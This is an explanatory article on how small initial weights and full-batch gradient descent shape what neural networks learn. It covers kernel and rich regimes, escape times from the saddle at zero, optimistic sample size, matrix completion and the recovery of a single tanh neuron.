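# Small initial weights and full-batch gradient descent: how the starting scale shapes what a neural network learns

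## What initial weights and full-batch training control

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples. Practitioners usually draw each weight's starting value at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve is the initialisation scale. The scale matters because a network with more weights than examples can fit the same examples in many ways, and the starting point helps determine which of them training reaches.

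Experiments that test whether a network can recover a known function from few examples usually start with tiny weights and use the whole data set for every training step. Models with only two weights are enough to show the reasons for both choices.

### Fitting the examples and recovering the target

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, where θ is the list of all its weights. Given n examples, each an input with a label y, the squared loss is the average of (f(x; θ) − y)² over the examples. It is zero only if the network fits every example exactly, which is interpolation. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

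θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇loss(θ(t))

Here ∇loss is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone can record every weight and gradient during training, and that the obstacle to a theory is how complicated the interactions are.

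Full-batch training computes the gradient over all n examples at every step. Mini-batch training, the norm for large networks, uses a small random subset each time, which takes less computation per step but adds noise. Without that noise, the same data and starting weights lead to the same final weights, which makes full-batch training useful for studying the effect of the starting weights. Simon and colleagues cite work in which stronger mini-batch noise, like smaller starting weights, increased a network's tendency to learn a task one simple component at a time. An experiment with noisy gradients would therefore mix the effects of the noise and the starting weights. Passing over all the data at every step takes negligible computation for a few dozen examples but is impractical for a language model.

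Theorists usually also let the learning rate shrink to zero. The weights then follow a smooth path called gradient flow, given by dθ/dt = −∇loss(θ). One unit of time on this path corresponds to about 1/η steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, so a result about time converts directly into a number of steps.

A model is overparameterised, roughly, when it has more parameters than examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models*, give the example f = (θ₁ + θ₂)x, which has two weights but needs only one example, since only their sum matters. They instead count effective parameters, meaning the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function, taken at the weights where that number is largest. In their sense, a model is overparameterised when it has fewer examples than effective parameters.

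A model can therefore fit the examples without learning the function behind them. For example, f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ fits a single example, the input (1, 1) with label 2, whenever its two weights add up to 2. Suppose the label came from the target function 2x₁, whose weights are (2, 0). The gradient always points along (1, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both solutions fit the example, but neither recovers the target. On the input (1, 0), they predict 1 and 2.5, while the right answer is 2.

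The loss is the same at (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5), so the training procedure determines which one is reached. A linear model moves to the solution nearest its initial weights. This tendency towards certain solutions, which the loss doesn't specify, is the procedure's implicit bias. In a linear model, starting near zero only removes the effect of the random initial weights, so training always reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, whatever the target. In a network with several layers, the initial scale also changes which kind of solution training tends to reach.

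### Kernel and rich regimes

Near its starting weights θ₀, any smooth network is close to a straight-line approximation:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the linear approximation, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only sets the weight on each. These features matter only through the product K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), the tangent kernel, which measures how much a step that corrects the output on x also moves the output on x′. If the approximation stays accurate until training stops, the network is in the kernel regime and behaves like linear regression on features fixed at initialization. If the features change substantially, it is in the rich regime.

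The approximation always holds for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the less expected case in which it holds to the end. Earlier work had tied this behaviour to very wide networks; they traced it to scale. Their argument compares two effects of a single gradient step, the relative drop in the loss and the relative change in the features. For squared loss, the drop is much the larger of the two when

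κ = (distance from initial output to labels) × (curvature of the output in the weights) / (slope of the output in the weights)²

is far below 1. Multiply the network's output by a factor α and the curvature and the slope both grow by α, so κ falls as 1/α. The distance in the numerator has to stay bounded for this to work. Large starts therefore come with a trick that sets the initial output to zero, such as giving every neuron a twin whose contribution has the opposite sign.

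Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, make the same point in terms of the starting weights. They consider models whose output scales as the D-th power of the weights, so that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. Many standard networks without bias terms have this property, with D equal to the number of layers. If such a model starts at α times some fixed set of weights, its gradient ∇f scales as α^(D−1), because differentiating a D-th power leaves a (D−1)-th power. The tangent kernel, a product of two gradients, scales as α^(2(D−1)). To change the output by one unit, the weights need to move by only about α^−(D−1), which is a change of α^−D relative to their size α. With three layers and α = 10, this relative change is about one part in a thousand, so the features barely change.

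The smallest model in which both regimes appear is f = uv, a chain of two weights that should produce the number 1, with loss (uv − 1)²/2. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = (1 − uv)v and dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v makes their right-hand sides equal, so u² − v² stays constant, which is enough to find where any run ends. From the large start (10, 0), where the output is zero, training ends at about (10.0005, 0.1). The tangent kernel, u² + v², goes from 100 to 100.02, and the model has in effect fitted a straight line of slope 10 in v. From the small start (0.0001, 0.0001), training ends at (1, 1), and the kernel grows by a factor of a hundred million. Both runs fit perfectly, but every solution of uv = 1 is the same function, so this example cannot be used to compare how well the two regimes generalise.

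Chizat and colleagues tested the effect of initial scale by training a student network on data labelled by a teacher network. The teacher had two layers and three ReLU neurons (units that output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise), and the student was a wider network of the same type. With 15 examples in two dimensions, the neurons of a student with small initial weights turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons. A student with large initial weights also brought the training loss close to zero, but its neurons hardly moved and did not align with the teacher's. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 neurons, test error rose with the initialisation scale and levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

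They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when an output multiplier of ten million forced it into the kernel regime. I would put less weight on that gap than on the teacher-student result. This linearised network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its own training data, so much of the shortfall comes from slow optimisation rather than a bad choice among the functions that fit the data.

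This evidence favours leaving the kernel regime, but it doesn't show that smaller initial weights are always better. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says it is still a conjecture that small initial weights lead deep networks in general towards simple functions. The two regimes are also ends of a continuum, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the middle generalises best for some tasks. For one two-layer model, Woodworth's group derived the exact penalty that connects the two ends.

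### The time it takes to leave zero

Small initial weights make training slow at first, as in the example f = uv. At u = v = 0 both derivatives of the loss are zero, so a run that starts exactly there never moves, and a run that starts nearby moves slowly at first. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if u and v move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs.

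Set u = v = α. The two equations collapse into one, du/dt = u(1 − u²). While u is small this is nearly du/dt = u, so u grows as αe^t and approaches 1 after about ln(1/α) units of time. The exact solution agrees. The output p = u² satisfies

p/(1 − p) = e^(2t) α²/(1 − α²)

and it reaches one half at t = ½ ln((1 − α²)/α²), which for small α is ln(1/α) to high accuracy. From α = 10^−4 that is 9.2 units of time, or roughly 920 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. From α = 10^−10 it is 23 units, or roughly 2,300 steps.

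The loss barely changes for most of this time. Starting from 10^−4, u takes half of the 9.2 units to reach 0.01, and by then the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4999. The climb from 1% to 99% of the target takes 4.6 units, however small the initial weights are. The long flat stretch before the sudden drop can easily look like a failed run, and someone who stops training during it may conclude that the model cannot learn the task.

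The assumption u = v is harmless because, near zero, the sum u + v grows as e^t while the difference u − v shrinks as e^−t. Almost any small random start therefore approaches the line u = v, with both weights positive or both negative. Only a start with exactly u = −v converges to the saddle at zero.

Now let the model be a product of L equal factors. Each factor obeys du/dt = u^(L−1)(1 − u^L), and near zero the last bracket is close to 1. Integrating from α up to a small threshold ϑ gives, for L of 3 or more, a time of

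[α^−(L−2) − ϑ^−(L−2)] / (L − 2)

The logarithm has become a power. With two factors the weights grow at a constant percentage rate, however small they are. With three, the percentage rate is proportional to u itself, so weights of 10^−4 grow by only a hundredth of a per cent per unit of time. To leading order the waiting times are:

| Number of factors | Start 10^−2 | Start 10^−4 | Start 10^−10 |
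|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^10 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^19 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, each entry stands for a hundred times as many steps. A larger learning rate reduces the number of steps proportionally, but the curvature of the loss near the solution limits how large the rate can be. Rounding can also prevent training altogether. With three factors at 10^−10, each step changes a weight by one part in 10^12. Single-precision numbers carry only about seven digits, so rounding removes the change and the weights stay at their initial values.

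Shrinking the initial weights therefore adds little training time in two-layer models but much more in deeper ones. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same two laws for networks that multiply whole matrices with no nonlinearity between them: a wait of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^−(L−2) for L > 2 layers. They describe a trade-off in which training from large weights converges fast but shows no preference for simple solutions, while training from very small weights has that preference but takes a time that grows without limit as the weights shrink. Even with two layers, the logarithm measures only the time the weights take to move away from zero. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds that in two-layer diagonal models, a smaller start also slows the final approach to the solution.

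Making only some layers small partly avoids the long wait in deep networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, made only the first r layers small, at scale ε, and left the others at ordinary size. The wait then depends on r, not on the total depth L. As ε shrinks, the wait does not grow for one small layer, grows as ln(1/ε) for two, and grows as ε^−(r−2) for three or more. The reason can be seen in a chain of single weights, where the ordinary-sized weights hardly move during the escape. They therefore act as a constant multiplier, and the small weights obey the same equation as before with r in place of L.

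Their proof covers gradient flow in networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, but not ReLU. It also requires some linear correlation between inputs and labels, and the waiting time is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set one constant from a single run for each r and predicted the other waiting times closely. The predictions also held under gradient descent with finite steps and under mini-batch noise. The theorem covers training only up to the first escape, so it leaves open whether a deep network with two small layers ends up with the same preference for simple solutions as one in which every layer is small.

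### Four ways of stating the scale

Papers report the initialisation scale in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so a variance of 10^−20 means weights of typical size 10^−10. Mistaking that variance for the weight size would give a wait of 46 units instead of 23 in the two-layer example above. Zhang and colleagues refer to small variance in their text but plot the standard deviation in a figure. Woodworth and colleagues multiply a fixed starting point by α. Chizat and colleagues mostly multiply the network's output instead. For a model that scales as the D-th power of its weights, multiplying the output by α corresponds to multiplying the weights by α^(1/D).

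Exponents of the width, the number of neurons in a layer, cause the most confusion between papers. Jacot and colleagues set the variance to width^−γ. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) sets the standard deviation to (1/d)^γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. A larger γ means smaller initial weights in both cases, but for a layer of size 1,000 and γ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.03 under the first convention and 0.001 under the second.

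Width also affects what counts as small. In the deep linear networks that Jacot's group studied, training starts near a solution when the variance of the initial weights is above 1/width, and near a saddle when it is below. By this threshold, a standard deviation of 0.03 is small at width 100 but large at width 10,000, although the result describes the limit of infinite width and is only a rough guide at any finite width. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) instead defines its regimes by whether the relative change in the input weights during training tends to zero, stays of order one or grows without bound as the network gets wider.

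## Recovering known functions from fewer examples than parameters

A linear model with three independent parameters needs three examples to recover its target, whatever the target is. Some nonlinear models need fewer for some targets. Zhang and colleagues worked out the minimum number needed in the most favourable case, then trained small models with full-batch gradient descent from tiny initial weights to see how close training comes to that minimum.

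They compare their estimate to a conservation law in chemistry. Because reactions conserve elements, graphite can in principle become diamond, but copper cannot become gold. The law doesn't guarantee that any particular furnace will make diamonds. Similarly, the estimate gives the number of examples at which recovery becomes possible, and only experiments can show whether training achieves it.

### Model rank and optimistic sample size

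Suppose some setting θ′ of a model's M weights expresses the target f* exactly, and training starts very close to θ′. The model then behaves like its linear approximation at θ′, with its M derivatives as the features. A derivative that is a multiple or a sum of the others adds nothing new, so what matters is the number of independent ones. That number is the model rank at θ′:

R(θ′) = dim span{∂f(·; θ′)/∂θ₁, …, ∂f(·; θ′)/∂θ_M}

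A linear model with R independent features has R coefficients, so determining them takes R examples that give independent equations. With fewer examples, the weights can move in some direction that changes the function but leaves every training output the same.

Different settings of the weights can express the same target and still have different ranks. The optimistic sample size of the target is the lowest of these ranks:

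R(f*) = min R(θ′), over all θ′ with f(·; θ′) = f*

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that training starts near the best of these settings, which nobody could arrange without knowing the target. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a start is possible, since a random draw has a positive chance, however small, of landing near any given setting.

### A linear model and a nonlinear model with the same functions

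The models θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂θ₃x₂ can express exactly the same functions, but the second has a product of two weights in front of x₂.

In the linear model the derivatives are 1, x₁ and x₂ whatever the weights, so the rank is always 3. In the nonlinear model they are 1, x₁, θ₃x₂ and θ₂x₂. The last two are both multiples of x₂, so the rank is 3 unless θ₂ and θ₃ are both zero, when it is 2.

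The nonlinear model can express the target 1 + x₁ with θ₂ = 0 and θ₃ = 5, where the rank is 3, or with θ₂ = θ₃ = 0, where the rank is 2. The minimum rank is 2, so two examples could be enough. A target that involves x₂ requires both θ₂ and θ₃ to be nonzero, and its optimistic sample size is 3.

Zhang and colleagues drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 10^−4. They trained each model on one, two or three examples, using full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 until the training error fell below 10^−9, and averaged the test error over 100 random starts. The linear model needed three examples for every target, while the nonlinear model needed only two for the targets 1, x₁ and 1 + x₁.

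A hand calculation shows what the small weights contribute. Take two examples of the target 1 + x₁: the input (0, 1) with label 1 and the input (1, 2) with label 2. The function x₂ also fits both, and so does every mixture

(1 − p)(1 + x₁) + p x₂

The data do not determine p, and its correct value is 0. When its weights start at zero, the linear model converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has p = 2/3.

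In the nonlinear model, let θ₀ and θ₁ start at zero and let θ₂ and θ₃ both start at σ. Both examples satisfy x₂ = 1 + x₁. Under gradient flow, the percentage growth rate of θ₂ and θ₃ therefore equals the sum of the rates at which θ₀ and θ₁ rise:

d(ln θ₂)/dt = dθ₀/dt + dθ₁/dt

By the end of training θ₀ and θ₁ have each risen to 1 − p, so θ₂ has grown from σ to σe^(2(1−p)). Since p is the product θ₂θ₃, this gives an exact equation for the outcome:

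p = σ² e^(4(1−p))

The table shows its solutions. The last column assumes that the two coordinates of each test input are independent standard normal variables, which makes the mean squared error 3p².

| Starting size σ of θ₂ and θ₃ | Final p | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 10^−2 | 0.0053 | 9 × 10^−5 |
| 10^−4 | 5.5 × 10^−7 | 9 × 10^−13 |

The weights θ₂ and θ₃ grow during training, but only by a factor of about 7, because θ₀ and θ₁ fit the data first and remove the error that drives the growth. If θ₂ and θ₃ start small enough, they are still negligible at the end. The recovery is never perfect, because a trace of x₂ of order σ² remains.

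The same two examples could also have come from the target x₂. The nonlinear model would still learn 1 + x₁, with a mean squared error of 3, compared with 1/3 for the linear model. The product θ₂θ₃ biases the model toward functions without x₂, which saves an example when the target lacks x₂ but does harm when the target includes it. An optimistic sample size therefore depends on both the model and the target, and a model that needs few examples for one target may have no advantage for another.

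### Completing a matrix

Matrix completion means recovering a whole table of numbers from some of its entries. The model is a product AB of two d-by-d weight matrices, and each observed entry counts as one example. The rank r of the target matrix is its number of independent rows.

If A has rank r_A and B has rank r_B, Zhang and colleagues find that the model rank at that setting is

d² − (d − r_A)(d − r_B)

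Neither factor can have a lower rank than the target, so the minimum is 2rd − r², reached when both factors have rank exactly r. This is how many numbers it takes to specify a d × d matrix of rank r. Its r independent rows take rd numbers, and each of the other d − r rows is a combination of those, which takes r numbers, for a total of rd + r(d − r) = 2rd − r².

For a 4-by-4 matrix of rank 1, 2, 3 or 4, the optimistic sample size is 7, 12, 15 or 16, respectively. The model has 32 weights, and its rank can be at most 16. Here too, the model rank depends on the choice of setting. If A has full rank, the model rank is 16 even when the target has rank 1.

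Zhang and colleagues tested eight target matrices, two of each rank, with 1 to 16 observed entries. They again used initial weights with variance 10^−8, full batches and a stopping error of 10^−9, but with a learning rate of 0.05 and 50 random starts. The test error first approached zero at the predicted number of entries.

Only half of these targets seriously test the formula, since observing 15 or 16 of the 16 entries leaves little or nothing to predict. The appendix also prints the same rank-2 matrix as both the third and fifth targets, although the fifth should have rank 3. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to supply their own rank-3 matrix.

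Recovery depends on which entries the model sees as well as how many. Seven entries determine a rank-1 matrix with no zeros only if they link all four rows and all four columns into one connected pattern. Of the 11,440 ways to choose seven entries out of sixteen, 4,096 do this, or about 36%. No method could recover the matrix from the other choices, because they leave some rows and columns free to change scale relative to the rest. So the agreement at seven entries holds for a favourable choice of entries as well as a favourable start. A later section discusses why training from small weights favours low-rank matrices.

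### Tanh networks

Zhang and colleagues then turned to networks with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ · x)

where x has d coordinates and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that passes through zero. Each neuron contributes d + 1 derivatives: tanh(wᵢ · x), from its output weight aᵢ, and aᵢ tanh′(wᵢ · x)xⱼ, from each of its d input weights.

If a target needs at least k neurons, k neurons of the wide network can express it while every weight of the remaining neurons is zero. Because tanh(0) = 0, the derivatives with respect to those zero weights all vanish, and the model rank is k(d + 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that no other setting of the weights that expresses the target has a lower rank, so the optimistic sample size is k(d + 1), which doesn't depend on the width m. They call this free expressiveness in width, meaning that extra neurons let a network express more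 functions without raising the optimistic sample size of the ones it could already express.

Their test target had five inputs:

f*(x) = tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃) + tanh(0.6x₂ + 0.8x₃ + x₄) + tanh(0.6x₃ + 0.8x₄ + x₅)

A fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every input, needs three neurons for this. The networks in the experiment had a bias for each neuron, a constant added inside the tanh. Each neuron therefore has 5 input weights, 1 bias and 1 output weight, for a total of 7 × 3 = 21 parameters. The formula without biases would give 18.

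A convolutional network slides one small set of weights, called a kernel, along the input. The three terms of the target use the same weights, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, at three positions, so a single kernel is enough. A network with one kernel has 7 parameters, made up of 3 kernel weights, 1 shared bias and 3 output weights, one for each position.

The thresholds are therefore 21 and 7 examples, and they should stay the same however wide the network is. Zhang and colleagues trained five sizes of each type:

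| Kernels | Convolutional parameters | Fully connected neurons | Fully connected parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 210 |
| 34 | 238 | 102 | 714 |
| 100 | 700 | 300 | 2,100 |

The networks in the top row have no more parameters than they need, so the interesting results are for the larger ones. Each network was trained on between 1 and 63 examples and tested on 1,000, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and labels from the target function. The starting weights had variance 10^−20 (σ = 10^−10). Training used full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate tuned between 0.05 and 0.5.

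In Zhang and colleagues' figure, the dashed line marking the optimistic sample size stays fixed as the networks grow. They describe the number of examples each network needed as close to this line over a wide range of network sizes, which is a looser claim than an exact match. But the largest fully connected network had 2,100 parameters and no training set had more than 63 examples, so even a threshold only near 21 is far below what one would expect from the parameter count.

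The gap between the two architectures is larger for images. Suppose a single 3-by-3 kernel can express the target on a 28-by-28 image. The kernel fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so a convolutional network has an optimistic sample size of 9 + 676 = 685. If each position has its own kernel weights, the figure is 676 × 10 = 6,760. A fully connected network has 784 input weights and one output weight for each neuron, which gives 676 × 785 = 530,660 if the target needs 676 separate neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a designer can add neurons freely but should be sparing with connections. They calculated these figures but did not test them at this image size. With five inputs, they measured a gap between sample sizes of 7 and 21.

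### Larger weights need more examples

Zhang and colleagues also varied the initialisation scale in two of the tasks, recovering 1 + x₁ with the nonlinear toy model and completing a rank-1 matrix. They trained with full batches and a learning rate of 0.05, and averaged over 50 random starts. At the smallest scales, both models recovered their targets at the optimistic sample sizes, 2 and 7 respectively. With larger initial weights, they needed considerably more examples.

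Small initial weights matter most when there are barely enough examples to recover the function. Extra examples made the starting scale less important, as the toy calculation would predict. A third example in general position removes the freedom in p, and then any starting weights from which training fits the data lead to the right answer.

Model rank may explain the pattern in the matrix task. When all the weights are zero, every derivative of AB is zero and the model rank is 0. A small random start is close to that point. Large random matrices A and B both have full rank, so training begins at a model rank of 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training from a small start raises the rank gradually until the model can fit the data. A model that stops at the first fit would end with an optimistic sample size no larger than the number of examples it saw. In the version of their paper published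 in 2025, they say that how training produces this preference is an open problem. Their leading candidate for neural networks is condensation, the clustering of neurons around a few directions, which a later section describes for ReLU networks.

### Why these settings

Zhang and colleagues say they chose a small variance because near-optimistic performance in the matrix task depended on it. They don't explain why they went down to 10^−20 for the tanh networks when 10^−8 had been enough for the smaller models.

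The toy model offers a plausible answer. In the example above, the two examples were well spread and θ₂ grew by a factor of about 7. Suppose that the random draw had instead produced the inputs (0, 0) and (0.1, 1), with labels 1 and 1.1. On these examples x₂ equals 10x₁, and the equation for the outcome becomes

p = σ² e^(20(1−10p))

Starting from σ = 10^−4, the model ends with p = 0.026 and a coefficient of 0.74 on x₁, where the correct values are 0 and 1. Starting from σ = 10^−10, it ends with p at about 5 × 10^−12 and recovers the function almost exactly. Training from smaller initial weights can tolerate more awkward data, which are hard to avoid when the number of examples is at or just above the minimum.

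That margin adds little training time in a two-layer network, where the wait near zero grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. The slowdown can be greater on larger problems. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, warn that small initial weights may slow convergence considerably and increase the computation needed for training. (Xu and Zhang also worked on the 2023 paper.) The overview describes an alternative, dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each step. In the experiments it reviews, dropout with initial weights of ordinary size also made neurons cluster, and it reached a low loss sooner than small initial weights did. So small initial weights are probably not the only way to get this kind of simplicity, although the overview doesn't report sample-size experiments with dropout.

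The 2023 paper doesn't explain why it uses full batches, but the usual reasons apply. With at most 63 examples, computing the exact gradient takes very little compute, and mini-batches, like dropout, would add noise to an estimate that should depend only on the data and the initial weights.

The stated purpose of tuning the learning rate was to improve generalisation. This suits a paper about the best achievable case, because failure at one badly chosen learning rate would prove little. The tuning could also have changed which solution the tanh networks reached, not just how fast they trained, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which large learning rates encouraged condensation.

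### The tuning objection

Zhang and colleagues write that they tuned the learning rate "for a better generalization performance". Their appendix describes a training set and a test set of 1,000 examples, but no separate validation set. This suggests that they chose the learning rate by its test error, although they don't say so.

The results are good evidence that a suitable learning rate exists, even with tuning on the test set. Such tuning often inflates results because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, but luck is a poor explanation here. The labels have no noise, and a network trained on 21 examples is very unlikely to match the target almost exactly on 1,000 fresh inputs unless it has recovered the function.

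They are much weaker evidence that someone with only 21 examples could find it. Several learning rates may fit all 21 examples perfectly but lead to different functions, in which case the training error can't be used to choose between them. Holding back a few examples for validation doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves fewer than the threshold of 21 for training. The 1,000 test examples supplied information about the target that a learner at the threshold would not have.

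How much this matters depends on how finely they tuned. They adjusted the learning rate "in each setup", which could mean once per architecture, or separately for every width and every number of examples. Separate tuning would make the transition near the dashed line look sharper than it would at any single learning rate. Reporting the test error at every learning rate they tried would resolve this concern, as would choosing the rate using only the training loss.

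The objection doesn't apply to the toy models or the matrices, where the learning rate was the same for every target and every number of examples. Those results are cleaner evidence that gradient descent can match the optimistic sample size, though they come from much simpler models.

### Noise, approximation and starting in the wrong place

In these experiments, the model could express every target exactly, and the labels were exact. The optimistic sample size depends heavily on both conditions. Adding a little random noise to each entry of a rank-1 matrix will almost certainly give it rank 4, which raises its optimistic sample size from 7 to 16. Seven entries might still give a good approximation in practice, but the theory covers only exact recovery and doesn't describe how the error grows as a target moves away from a simple one. Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger model for a target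 that the model cannot express, but if a function takes 500 neurons to express, its optimistic sample size is also based on 500 neurons.

The assumption of a favourable start can matter just as much. In the model f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where each input has its own product of weights, a target with k nonzero coefficients has an optimistic sample size of k, by the same reasoning as for θ₂θ₃x₂. One example should therefore be enough for the target 2x₁. But 2x₂ also has an optimistic sample size of 1, and both functions fit the example (1, 1) with label 2. A start near the best setting for 2x₁ leads to the right answer only because the initial weights already nearly represent it. From near zero, no training procedure could determine which function produced the label.

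Zhang and colleagues are aware of the gap. They cite a result for a closely related model, where training from small weights recovers such targets from on the order of k log d examples, with d the number of inputs. That is more than k but still far below d when few of the inputs matter.

The estimate also does not account for training time. If each coefficient is a product of L weights instead of two, the optimistic sample size is still k, and Zhang and colleagues expect such models to behave alike. But products of three or more tiny weights take far longer to move away from zero than products of two. Two models can therefore have the same optimistic sample size even though only one would finish training from weights of 10^−10 in a reasonable time.

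### The local linear recovery guarantee

A later paper by four of the same six researchers, *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (2024), formalises the idea of a favourable start using a condition that is weaker than full recovery and easier to prove things about. Roughly, a target meets the condition for n examples if it is the only solution on those examples for the model linearised at some parameter setting that expresses the target. The optimistic sample size is the smallest n that guarantees this.

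The main result covers networks of any depth. If a narrow network can express the target, the optimistic sample size in any wider network of the same depth is at most the number of parameters in the narrow one. The proof places the narrow network inside the wide one and sets the extra weights to zero, as in the tanh case. For example, a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has 24 + 20 + 5 = 49 parameters, counting biases. Widening both hidden layers to 100 neurons raises the count to 10,801, but any function the small network can express still has an optimistic sample size of at most 49 in the large one.

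The 2023 paper already contained this bound and the exact formulas for two-layer tanh networks. The later paper adds a precise statement of what the bound guarantees. For deeper networks, the bound remains an upper limit, so the true optimistic sample size could be lower.

The guarantee is limited because it is both local and linear. In the toy model, training on two examples from a start at distance ε from the best setting for 1 + x₁ leaves an error of order ε² in the coefficient of x₂. The linearised model predicts no error because it drops the product θ₂θ₃. So even a favourable start gives exact recovery only in the limit as ε goes to zero.

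More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover a start near zero, where all the experiments begin. This hardly matters for the target 1 + x₁, since the best setting has θ₂ = θ₃ = 0 and a small start already has those two weights almost right. For a rank-1 matrix, however, the best setting has two sizeable factors of rank 1, so gradient descent has to start from two tiny full-rank matrices and enlarge one component of them while the other three stay small.

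## Recovering a single neuron: what stays random when the weights start near zero

Shrinking the initial weights does not remove their randomness. One neuron's weights may be 10^−8 and another's 2 × 10^−8, and that ratio survives however small both become. Zhao, Bai and Zhang (2024), in *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target*, studied its effect in a network with two tanh neurons and one input:

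f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂)

The target is tanh(x + 1), a single neuron of the same type. The network has six parameters, and the optimistic sample size of the target is three, the number of parameters in one neuron.

### Two families of exact solutions

The network can express the target in two ways. In the shared family, both neurons have w = b = 1 and their output weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1. Only the split is free, so this family is a line in the six-dimensional space of weights. In the switched-off family, one neuron equals the target and the other is idle, with an output weight of zero. The idle neuron's w and b can take any values, so this family is a plane. The line and the plane meet where the idle neuron also has w = b = 1. Swapping the neurons, or flipping the sign of all three weights of a neuron, gives mirror copies of both families.

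The families differ in how many examples it takes to rule out wrong solutions nearby, and in how fast training converges to them.

### Growth away from zero

While the weights are tiny, tanh(z) is nearly z and the network's output is negligible, so the error on each example is simply its label. Take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors. Each neuron then follows

da/dt = Aw + Bb, dw/dt = Aa, db/dt = Ba

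where A is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples and B is the sum of yᵢ. Write γ for the vector (A, B), g for its length and p = (Aw + Bb)/g for the component of (w, b) along γ. The equations reduce to

da/dt = gp and dp/dt = ga

As in the chain uv, only the sum a + p grows, here as e^(gt). The part of (w, b) at right angles to γ stays where it was. If C is the initial value of a + p, the neuron soon has

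a ≈ ½Ce^(gt) and (w, b) ≈ ½Ce^(gt) γ/g

So every neuron grows along the same direction, and only the factor C differs between them. Up to a constant, C is the projection of the neuron's initial weights onto that direction.

The data determine the direction, which generally differs from the target's. For six evenly spaced inputs from −2 to 2, γ is about (5.1, 2.4), so at first w is about twice b in each neuron, whereas the two are equal in the target. The neurons turn towards the target only once the network's output is large enough to change the errors.

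Zhao and colleagues call the relative sizes of the neurons' C values the initial imbalance ratio. With two neurons, symmetry reduces it to one number between 0 and 1, the smaller |C| divided by the larger. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so if the initial weights are independent normal variables, it has the same distribution at a scale of 10^−20 as at 10^−2.

### The limit of vanishing scale

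Zhao and colleagues prove two theorems about gradient flow in two-layer networks of any width. The first requires an activation function, such as tanh but not ReLU, that is twice continuously differentiable, equals zero at zero and has a nonzero slope there. The vector γ must also be nonzero. If a fixed initialization is multiplied by α, and time is shifted by ln(1/α)/g to offset the longer time spent near zero, the run converges to a limiting path as α goes to zero. The imbalance ratio alone determines that path.

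Their proof also bounds how far a real run is from the limit at any fixed time. For this network the bound is of order √α, which is 10^−4 at a scale of 10^−8 and 10^−10 at a scale of 10^−20. That may be why they used such small scales, although they don't give a reason.

The second theorem describes where training ends when the activation is analytic, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. If the limiting path stays bounded, it converges to a point that depends only on the imbalance ratio. If that point is also not a saddle, real runs end closer and closer to it as α shrinks, and a small change in the ratio moves the endpoint only slightly.

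Zhao and colleagues assume both conditions, boundedness and a non-saddle endpoint, without proof. They argue that weights seldom diverge in practice and cite a result that gradient methods almost never converge to saddles. That result covers almost every starting point in the six-dimensional space of weights, but the limiting paths fill only a two-dimensional surface in that space, so they could be among the exceptions. For example, when the ratio is exactly 0, the second neuron never leaves zero, so on a target that needs two neurons the path would generally end at a saddle.

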